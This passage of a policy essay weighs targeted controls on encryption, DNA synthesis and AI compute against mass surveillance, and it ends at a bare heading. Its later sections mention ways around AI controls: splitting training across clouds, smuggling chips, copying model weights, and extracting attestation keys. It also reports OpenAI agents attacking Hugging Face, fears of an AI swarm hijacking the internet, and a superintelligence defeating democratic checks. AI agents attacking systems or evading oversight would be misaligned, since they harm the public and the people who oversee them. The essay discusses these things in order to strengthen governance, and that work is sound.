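Targeted control of encryption failed, and the United States largely gave it up. Until the 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export software only with short keys, typically of 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke such a key in about eight days using spare time on his institute's computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

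US export controls failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later exported the program legally as printed books, which volunteers abroad scanned back into computers. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing customers. In January 2000 the government removed most of the restrictions.

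Export limits on encryption harmed ordinary people most. Criminals could still get strong encryption, while many internet users abroad had weak protection without knowing it. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption and that an attacker could force a connection to use it.

Police lost access to some encrypted evidence after 2000, but no catastrophe followed. This precedent gives only limited support to the case for open-weight models, because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a general-purpose AI model can also help someone plan an attack.

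### Which failures could surveillance have prevented?

The governments of Iraq, the Soviet Union and Syria broke their promises. Monitoring every citizen would have made no difference, because those governments would have run the monitoring. A Soviet version of Bostrom's freedom tags would have helped the authorities catch Pasechnik before he defected. Outside inspectors who can go where they choose, and other governments willing to act on their findings, do help against a state that cheats.

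Universal surveillance might have helped against Aum, the Paris bombers and the sender of the anthrax letters, who were individuals or small groups. But the police had strong leads on Aum, and the authorities already knew of several of the Paris attackers. The anthrax letters are a better argument for surveillance, although closer supervision of the few people with access to anthrax would have been far cheaper than watching everyone. Khan's network falls between the two groups, since private dealers did much of the work but all its known customers were governments.

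### What makes targeted control work

Four conditions seem to matter: the dangerous activity needs a scarce input, few suppliers provide it, the facilities that use it are hard to hide, and the legitimate industry gains from complying, as chemical companies do from easier trade. In the table, the ratings for past technologies are rough judgements from the cases above, and the last three rows apply the same conditions to AI.

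| Technology | Scarce input | Few suppliers | Visible facilities | Industry gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dangerous pathogens | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Explosive ingredients | No | No | No | Partly |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No |
| Training the largest AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
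| AI models on a company's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Open-weight models after release | No | No | No | No |

#### Training

Training the largest models resembles enriching uranium in several ways. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters of chips are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and regulators can count them. The supply chain is also very concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips.

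California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Finishing in 90 days would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. A company would struggle to hide that from its electricity supplier, and no household or small business would use anywhere near that much power.

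Chips can still be smuggled. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The lower figure is about a third of the chips in the example cluster, and the upper one would fill several such clusters. Whoever buys the chips still needs a large building and a great deal of power, but if the building is in a country that refuses inspectors, other governments may be able to see it but not do anything about it.

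The comparison between computing power and nuclear material becomes less accurate over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was when the IAEA chose the figure in the 1970s, but a threshold for computing power would have to keep falling as training methods improve.

Developers can rent chips as well as buy them, so controlling chip sales isn't enough. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train an advanced model. Banks already make similar checks to prevent money laundering. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs.

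Such a rule could exempt almost everyone. A student who rents eight chips for a week would be thousands of times below the threshold. But a determined customer could split a large job among several cloud companies, or use front companies to rent the chips, as Aum did to buy its chemicals. To catch this, cloud companies would have to find out who really owns a customer and compare their largest accounts, which would require sharing some commercial secrets with a regulator or with each other.

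#### Models on a company's servers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an account at any time, which gives it more control than a shop that can't take back the chemicals it has sold. The company could offer most functions to everyone and require proof of identity and purpose for a few dangerous ones, as the EU does with concentrated chemicals. OpenAI's arrangement for approved cyber testers already works somewhat like this.

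An AI company could also learn far more about its customers than a shop assistant who sees one purchase, because it could read everything that millions of people ask about their health, work and politics. A rule modelled on the explosives regulation would limit reports to specified dangers and warning signs. Without those limits, customer checks could grow into the general monitoring that the regulation tried to avoid.

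Theft is the main weakness. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. The IAEA's accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stock shrinks, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Companies have to catch the copying while it happens.

#### Open-weight models

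Once released, an open-weight model is hard to control for the same reasons encryption was in the 1990s. There is no supplier who can refuse a customer and no facility to inspect.

Before release, however, a government can still regulate the few developers able to train the most capable models. It could require tests and forbid the release of any model that gives serious help with biological weapons. It would need the cooperation of other countries, particularly China, because a single foreign release would defeat the rule, just as foreign encryption defeated American restrictions on encryption. It would also have to judge each model correctly before release, because it could not recall the model afterward.

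The industry's incentives are more troubling in AI than in chemicals. Large developers can gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This may make them willing to comply, but such rules also strengthen the companies whose power worries Acemoglu.

### Bostrom's likely answer

Bostrom would probably say that these controls worked because the technologies happened to need something scarce. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, he considers what would happen if nuclear weapons did not. He would add that we can't conclude much from having survived so far without inventing a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, because no one would be left to record the history if we had invented one.

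He is clearly right about nuclear weapons. Encryption also supports his view, since it required no scarce input and the controls on it collapsed. None of the five cases involves a technology that almost anyone could use to kill millions, so none tests his hypothesis directly.

His answer fits chemical and biological weapons less well. Their raw materials have been available for decades, yet attacks on the scale of Aum's are extremely rare. Aum had more money and expertise than nearly any other private group, and its attempts to use biological weapons failed completely. Skill, organisation and the wish to kill large numbers of people seem to have been the scarce inputs. A capable AI model might supply the skill, so the record from before such models existed may be too reassuring, and the exception strengthens his argument.

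Scarcity also depends partly on policy. Uranium is common in the earth's crust, but enrichment plants are few, partly because governments worked to keep them few. European legislators introduced checks on chemicals that had been on open sale. A government facing a new danger can therefore look for a step that only a few people need to take, and make that step harder, before it considers watching everybody. An attacker with an excellent open-weight model would still need equipment and genetic material, which is why some biologists want suppliers to check DNA orders by encrypted screening. If attackers could manage without any of these suppliers, Bostrom's case for much broader policing would be far stronger.

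## Can monitoring be kept narrow?

Much broader policing would have to pick a few dangerous people out of everybody else. If Bostrom's guess of one undeterrable person in a million is right, there are about 8,000 of them among 8 billion people. Suppose software watching everyone flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent people, which is probably far better than any real system could do. It would flag about 7,900 dangerous people and 8 million innocent ones.

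An alarm makes it much more likely that someone is a plotter, but the starting odds are tiny:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (0.99 / 0.001) ≈ (1 / 1,000,000) × 990 ≈ 1 / 1,000

If an officer spent one day on each alarm, about 36,000 officers could check 8 million alarms in a year, which the world could afford. But someone who is harmless in January may be planning an attack by June, so the software would have to reassess people regularly. If it reassessed everyone weekly and its mistakes fell on different people each time, the work would take about 1.9 million officers, and roughly one innocent person in 20 would come under suspicion every year.

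The result changes if the police check only people who buy something an attack requires. The table shows the result if a million people buy it and the detector is no better than before.

| Group | Plotters in it | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,000 | 7,920 | 8 million | 0.1% |
| Buyers, if every plotter buys | 8,000 | 7,920 | 990 | 89% |
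| Buyers, if 80 plotters buy | 80 | 79 | 1,000 | 7% |

The last row is the most realistic, because most people who would like to destroy civilisation never order materials. With only a thousand false alarms, someone could phone each buyer's employer. The detector would still miss about one of the 80, which could be unacceptable if a single release could kill billions.

A defender of wider surveillance could propose adding a second detector. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the false alarms from 8 million to 8,000 and still flag about 7,840 of the plotters. But the two detectors would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist researching a plague. Real plotters are also so rare that nobody could test whether either detector catches 99 per cent of them.

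### One question, one answer

Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2018 talk that people too readily assume that more security means less privacy. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. A bomb-sniffing dog gives the officer a third option, since its bark reveals only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also see the dog and hear whether it barks, and so knows what the officer learned. Each false bark leads the officer to search an innocent person's bag, so a more accurate dog protects privacy better.

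Cryptography can do something similar with records. If one gang robs three banks, the police might want to know whose phones were near all three. Traditionally they would collect tens of thousands of people's records and compare them. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, so the police would receive only the one or two names that appear in the records for all three banks. Garfinkel believed that Estonia had already used such a method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' accounts.

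Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, give the general idea its name. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. They divide the problem into five parts, which a nightclub's age check can illustrate:

- Input privacy: software processes the customer's date of birth without showing it to anyone.
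- Output privacy: the answer "over 18" doesn't reveal the birthday. A club that could ask about every possible date would soon work it out, so the number of questions needs a limit.
- Input verification: a government's digital signature proves that the date is genuine.
- Output verification: the club can confirm that the software really compared the date with the age limit.
- Flow governance: rules determine who may change the question from 18 to 21, or from age to nationality.

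An ordinary driving licence fails the first test because it shows the bouncer a name and address as well as an age. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Hiring an inspector to check the licences instead creates what they call the recursive oversight problem, because someone then has to watch the inspector.

Nielsen's "provably beneficial surveillance" would have to solve all five parts at once. Mathematics can do a lot for the first four, but the fifth depends on people. By "provably", Nielsen means using proofs where they are available and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere, since he thinks a mathematical proof of the whole system is impossible in the real world. He suggests dividing the work among organisations with different motives, but leaves open how to build such a system.

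### How SecureDNA screens an order

Companies make DNA to order for medical and biological research. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, describes a comparison of more than 200 places where someone could intervene against engineered pathogens. Synthetic DNA was the most promising, because nearly every route to an engineered pathogen requires it and an order shows who the customer is and what they want. But an order may contain a valuable trade secret, and a complete list of hazards could help an attacker.

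SecureDNA, a free system launched in late 2022 by a Swiss foundation, compares the two without disclosing either. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe the steps:

1. Software at the DNA supplier cuts the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several key servers, computers that each hold a share of a secret key.
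3. The key servers apply their shares to the disguised piece and send it back.
4. The supplier's software removes the random number. This leaves a code that depends only on the piece and the key.
5. The software sends the codes to a database of hazards coded with the same key. The database looks for identical codes and replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated record of the check.

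An example with small numbers shows why the disguise works. Suppose the piece is 3, the random number is 2 and the key is 5. The supplier sends 3² = 9, and the key servers return 9⁵ = 59,049. The supplier takes the square root and gets 243, which is 3⁵, the same result the key would have produced from the original piece. The key servers received only 9, and the supplier never received the key. The real system uses enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that is impractical to reverse.

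If sequences were coded without a secret key, anyone could code every likely sequence in advance and use the results to look up which sequence a code stands for. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many requests they process. If any three of five servers are enough to apply the key, an intruder has to break into three of them before the operators next change each server's share of the key.

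| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | The order, which it has to make, and whether it matches a hazard | The rest of the hazard list |
| Key servers | How much screening a supplier requests | The order, the hazards and the result |
| Database | The order's length, any overlap with other orders, and which entries it matches | The order itself, and any hazard that isn't already public |

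Baum and colleagues write that, by design, nobody knows the whole list of hazards. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, describe a system that requires more trust in particular parties than this suggests. A curator fills the database, and the foundation generates the key, issues the certificates and releases the software. Sherman and colleagues also found a weakness in how parts of the system confirmed each other's identity, which SecureDNA has since fixed. They learned that the system's security relies partly on software that monitors for unusual behaviour, which they had not seen. So even with strong cryptography, the system depends on organisations that people can trust.

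#### Alarms, costs and use

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million DNA letters that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. It denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, four times the rate of false alarms in the example of 8 billion people. They count none of these denials as random errors, because every denied gene came from a close relative of the hazard it matched. But the customers were presumably almost all legitimate scientists, so a denial is very weak evidence that a customer is a plotter.

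This is tolerable because Baum and colleagues expect fewer than 100 denials a day worldwide, and a scientist can quickly resolve one. The biosafety officer signs a digital certificate listing the organisms the laboratory may work with. The scientist submits the certificate with the order and confirms her identity, for example with a physical key that costs 20 to 30 dollars. The system then notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers about the order.

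The computing is cheap. The prototype could screen 10 billion letters a year for about 8,000 dollars, and Baum and colleagues estimate that 50,000 dollars' worth of hardware could handle the world's orders for five years. These figures don't cover the people who maintain the list. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost 14.04 dollars per customer and an AI-assisted check cost 1.18 dollars.

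It is unclear how many suppliers use SecureDNA. Members of an industry consortium screen an estimated 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, using various tools. But RAND's *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* puts the number of known suppliers at more than 700, and outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them.

Since August 2025 the American standards agency NIST has run monthly tests of suppliers through SecureDNA and two other organisations. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the median participating supplier recognised 96.75 per cent of the dangerous sequences as of July 2026, but the results don't cover suppliers that didn't take part. When NIST placed twelve orders containing fragments of viruses, the suppliers followed up on nine and filled the other three without questions, in some cases perhaps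 because they recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

### Checking an AI training run

A treaty that limits AI training raises a similar problem. Inspectors want to know whether a developer has kept to the limit, but the developer doesn't want to show them its model or data. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the five parts of structured transparency to such problems, and warns that privacy often has to be balanced against the recipient's need to trust the answer.

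Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method for inspecting training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code from which nobody could reconstruct the model. The developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the record of the run that produced them. A computer that both sides trusted would then repeat a few short stretches of training and report only whether the results matched the record.

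Checking a small sample of chips can be enough to detect a secret run. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and a secret run uses 1,000 of them, inspectors who check 500 at random have only about a 0.7 per cent chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Sampling works here because the run occupies one chip in 100, whereas police looking for plotters are searching for one person in a million. But the inspectors have to know about all the chips. Repeating a calculation on AI chips also often gives slightly different results, so inspectors have to accept some difference, but not so much that a cheat could exploit it.

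A purely mathematical proof would remove the need for a trusted computer, but producing one is far too slow for the largest models. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one step for a model with a trillion parameters would take nearly three years on the same equipment, and training takes many thousands of steps.

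Secure hardware is closer to practical use. Some of Nvidia's AI chips can already produce a signed report on the software they are running. But in October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys used to sign Intel's version of these reports, which also undermined Nvidia's. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, because the government under inspection would have physical access to its own machines.

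*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends six overlapping layers of verification, from features inside chips to whistleblower protection. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. Verification without on-site auditors, as in Kokotajlo's Plan A, still seems to be at the research stage, whereas SecureDNA already works.

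### Who chooses the question

SecureDNA's list covers toxins and pathogens under American, European, Chinese and other export controls, along with viruses that can infect people. The cryptography is not limited to biology. The same method could be used to search private messages for a banned pamphlet without telling people what was being searched for. The public cannot check the list if it is kept secret to stop attackers from avoiding it. In 2024 all the entries were publicly known hazards, so a customer could see which one had caused a denial and dispute it. Customers could not do this if the entries were secret.

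Apple ran into this objection in 2021, when it planned to check photos that iPhone users uploaded to its cloud against a list of coded images of child sexual abuse. The design would have revealed nothing about other photos, but critics feared that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. When a flow of information is called ideal, Trask and colleagues ask "ideal for whom?" and point out that a company could use flawless privacy technology to manipulate its customers.

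*Security without Dystopia*, by Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency", proposes ways to limit changes to what a monitoring system searches for. A budget of 10,000 searches a year in a country of 50 million would rule out mass surveillance, since it would reach at most one person in 5,000 each year, assuming one search per person. Broader searches would require substantial evidence of a serious threat and the consent of several keyholders. These measures would stop a rogue official, and cryptography can make secret changes difficult. They are much weaker against open changes by a government that can appoint the keyholders, or by a legislature that raises the budget after an attack.

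Baum and colleagues raise a version of this problem. Suppliers could store encrypted records of past orders, and trusted parties could release the old keys after a catastrophe. This would help investigators find the source and might deter attackers, but it would also create an archive that a later government could open. Keeping no records would avoid that risk.

### What happens outside the system

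SecureDNA can't catch orders placed with a supplier that doesn't screen, and screening remained largely voluntary in 2026. IFP wants at least 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would then have a 72 per cent chance of meeting one that screened and recognised the order, but that chance would fall to almost zero if the attacker knew which suppliers didn't screen.

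IFP therefore wants to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers screen. It cites LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. In IFP's own model, however, screening does little good when few suppliers take part, and becomes rapidly more effective once more than 50 to 60 per cent do. Legislation would reach that level faster than voluntary adoption. But if nobody publishes which companies screen, the public can't easily tell which ones are neglecting it.

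Better technology would weaken even universal screening, just as it would weaken a limit on chips. Baum and colleagues expect AI protein-design tools to produce dangerous sequences that are not on any screening list.

Monitoring would be hardest to keep narrow for a technology with no scarce input. If anyone could make Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb from metal and glass, a monitoring system could still reveal only whether someone was making one. But it would need sensors in every home, and each false alarm would send the police to an innocent person's door.

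## Can the middle course last?

A monitoring system that starts narrow can widen after an attack, and a company that promises to be careful can change its mind when a rival catches up. So a policy that avoids both tyranny and catastrophe today also has to survive the pressures that will push people away from it.

### Does a middle course exist?

One way to measure access to an AI capability is to count the independent organisations that hold it. Suppose that at least 20 of them, such as courts, legislatures and competing companies, must hold it to prevent any one of them from dominating the rest, and that once more than 1,000 hold it, somebody will probably use it to cause a catastrophe. Any number from 20 to 1,000 is then a middle course. If a catastrophe instead becomes likely at ten holders, no middle course exists, because preventing domination still requires at least 20.

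Nobody knows the real numbers, but they clearly differ between capabilities. A court can resist a government without help making pathogens, so developers can withhold that help from nearly everyone without making tyranny more likely. Hospitals and newspapers need tools that find flaws in their own software, but criminals want the same tools. General skill at planning and strategy is the hardest case because it could help a small group seize power and comes in the same model as everything else.

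Developers can widen the range by blocking dangerous functions on their own servers, and better defences widen it too. Misalignment narrows it by limiting how many developers can safely build such systems.

### Adding up the yearly risks

Any constant yearly risk of disaster eventually leads to one, but the size of the risk determines how long a society is likely to last. The table adds the yearly risks of permanent tyranny and catastrophe, and includes two cases in which a risk falls.

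| Yearly risk of disaster | Chance of avoiding it for 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, constant | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 2%, constant | 36% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 2% at first, halving every ten years | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| 0.1% from each danger at first, but only one of them halves every ten years | 94% | 89% | 60% |

Over 500 years, a society that starts with a 2 per cent risk and keeps halving it does much better than one that stays at 0.2 per cent. But both dangers have to shrink. In the last row, the danger that stays at 0.1 per cent accounts for nearly all of the 500-year risk. So if a government gets steadily better at stopping bioterrorism but nobody gets better at restraining the government, society is safe only for a while.

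These percentages are illustrations, and they treat every disaster as final, although societies can recover from some.

### Panic after an attack

The United States has gone through one long cycle of panic and reform. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed within weeks of the attacks. The court accepted that everyone's records were relevant to terrorism investigations because analysts needed all of them to trace a suspect's contacts.

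Analysts could start from a suspicious phone number and follow its contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. The government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a single search could reach more than 420,000 numbers (75³).

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when The Guardian published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In January 2014 the oversight board, which had seen classified files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

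Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which forced Congress to vote. The USA Freedom Act, passed the next day, ended bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request those linked to a particular suspect. The agency stopped using this narrower power in 2019, after receiving records it had no right to, and the power lapsed in 2020.

The courts, the press and Congress did correct the programme, but it took nearly 14 years, and for almost 12 of those the public didn't know it needed correcting. It came to light because one person broke the law. An agency that used AI for most of its work would employ fewer people who could expose a programme like this. The programme was also unusually easy to give up because it had achieved so little. One that had stopped several attacks would have had far stronger defenders.

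Other surveillance powers lasted. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. In 2024 Congress renewed it and widened the range of businesses that must help. In January 2025 President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. One programme therefore seems to have been corrected while the wider expansion of surveillance lasted.

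Two parts of the correction are worth copying. Because the law had an expiry date, opponents only had to block the vote to renew it. The board could also examine secret evidence itself instead of relying on the agency's account. Governments could write both features into an emergency law on AI before they need one. The main AI measures of 2026 do little of this, because they mostly restrain companies and barely address what a frightened government may do.

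### Falling costs

Even without a panic, the computation needed to reach a given capability can fall. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As training becomes more efficient, equally capable models will fall below that threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, but it must identify such a model before designating it.

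Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than any that a voluntary promise provides, but the Commission can't use them to recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

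Safeguards can also get cheaper and better. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it built an automated system to search for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The company aimed to match or exceed what hundreds of outside testers, paid through a reward scheme, could find together. It says it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The result is encouraging, although Anthropic assessed it internally.

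### Promises under competition

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote this policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. But the change releases Anthropic from the pledge when the race is closest, which is also when every company has the most reason to cut corners.

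Seven months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

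1. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which would need government support to be lawful.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled overall pace. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

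According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next training process from November to January. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

The waiting period matters more as research speeds up. If a new generation takes 90 days, an extra 14 days slows the pace by about 13 per cent. If AI cut the 90 days to 7, the wait would triple the cycle to 21 days. However fast research became, the wait would allow at most about 26 successive generations a year, each helping to build the next. But the rule binds only one company, which can repeal it.

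Anthropic's shares jumped after the announcement, Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One day's price is weak evidence of investors' support, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks and whose valuation had already fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. The harder test will come if a rival releases a better model during the delay. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

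The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts they would constrain companies much. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. He also says the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who see only what a company chooses to show them can't confirm that it has slowed down.

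#### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document calling for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

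The accord could still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. An injured customer could then argue in court that a developer without independent audits had been careless. But somebody has to decide what counts as a proper audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, which is a good question, although her own firm sells accredited audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may perform them.

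Illinois has an audit law, so developers there have a duty they can't drop when a competitor gets ahead. But Congress could override state AI laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. If Congress instead set a weak national standard and barred states from going further, it would remove one of the few parts of the American system that doesn't depend on goodwill.

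### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. A country or company that slows down alone can't gain more time than its lead. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and drops to half speed while its rival continues as before. The rival gains half a month every month and catches up after 16 months. By then the leader has spent 16 months on 8 months' worth of progress, gaining 8 months for safety work. At a quarter of the speed, the rival catches up after about 11 months, and the leader has again gained 8.

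A leader who wants two years therefore needs a two-year lead or a rival who also slows down. Some rivals would slow down automatically, because they learn from the leader's published methods and models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would hold China back further by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. These restrictions make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they give China a reason to see talk of safety as a way to keep it behind.

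China has already reacted in this way. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto Romero, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump rejected the slowdown too, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments did agree in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could also cover uncontrollable agents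 and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

A hotline can keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But a hotline can't slow either side's AI development or verify that either is keeping its promises. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

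Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He described the limit as applying to "major" military operations, which leaves smaller ones open to dispute. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

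The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Agreements that depend on two men last only as long as both stay in office and remain friendly. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, have kept working through many changes of government.

### After superintelligence

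Some writers think no balance could survive a superintelligence, even one that did exactly what its owners wanted. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that democracy depends on nobody being able to do too much damage alone, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat all opposition. If the head of a government AI project refused to hand over the system, neither the president nor Congress could force him to, and democracy would continue only if he allowed it.

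The essay describes two ways out. In one, the superintelligence refuses orders that violate people's liberties, but people would have to build in that refusal so firmly that nobody could later correct a mistake in it. In the other, AI spreads widely at every stage, and each new generation is too weak to overpower all the copies of the one before.

A simple model shows how demanding the second condition is. Suppose the leader holds a share *s* of the world's AI computing and runs a new generation that is *k* times as powerful per chip as everyone else's. If power simply adds up, the leader can overpower the rest when

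*k* × *s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

The leader needs more than a third of the world's computing if the new generation is twice as powerful, but only about 9 per cent if it is ten times as powerful. Smaller steps between generations and wider ownership of chips therefore both protect the balance, and a society with more of one needs less of the other. This is a reason for speed limits even if misalignment is not a concern.

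Readers of the essay raised fair objections. The American scientists who built the atomic bomb didn't seize power with it, and Anthropic used its strongest model to help repair software when it could have kept the flaws secret. Several superintelligences might also check one another. But the scientists and Anthropic showed restraint while they were still under a stronger government, so their examples are less reassuring about how someone would act without one.

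#### Interim power or distributed power

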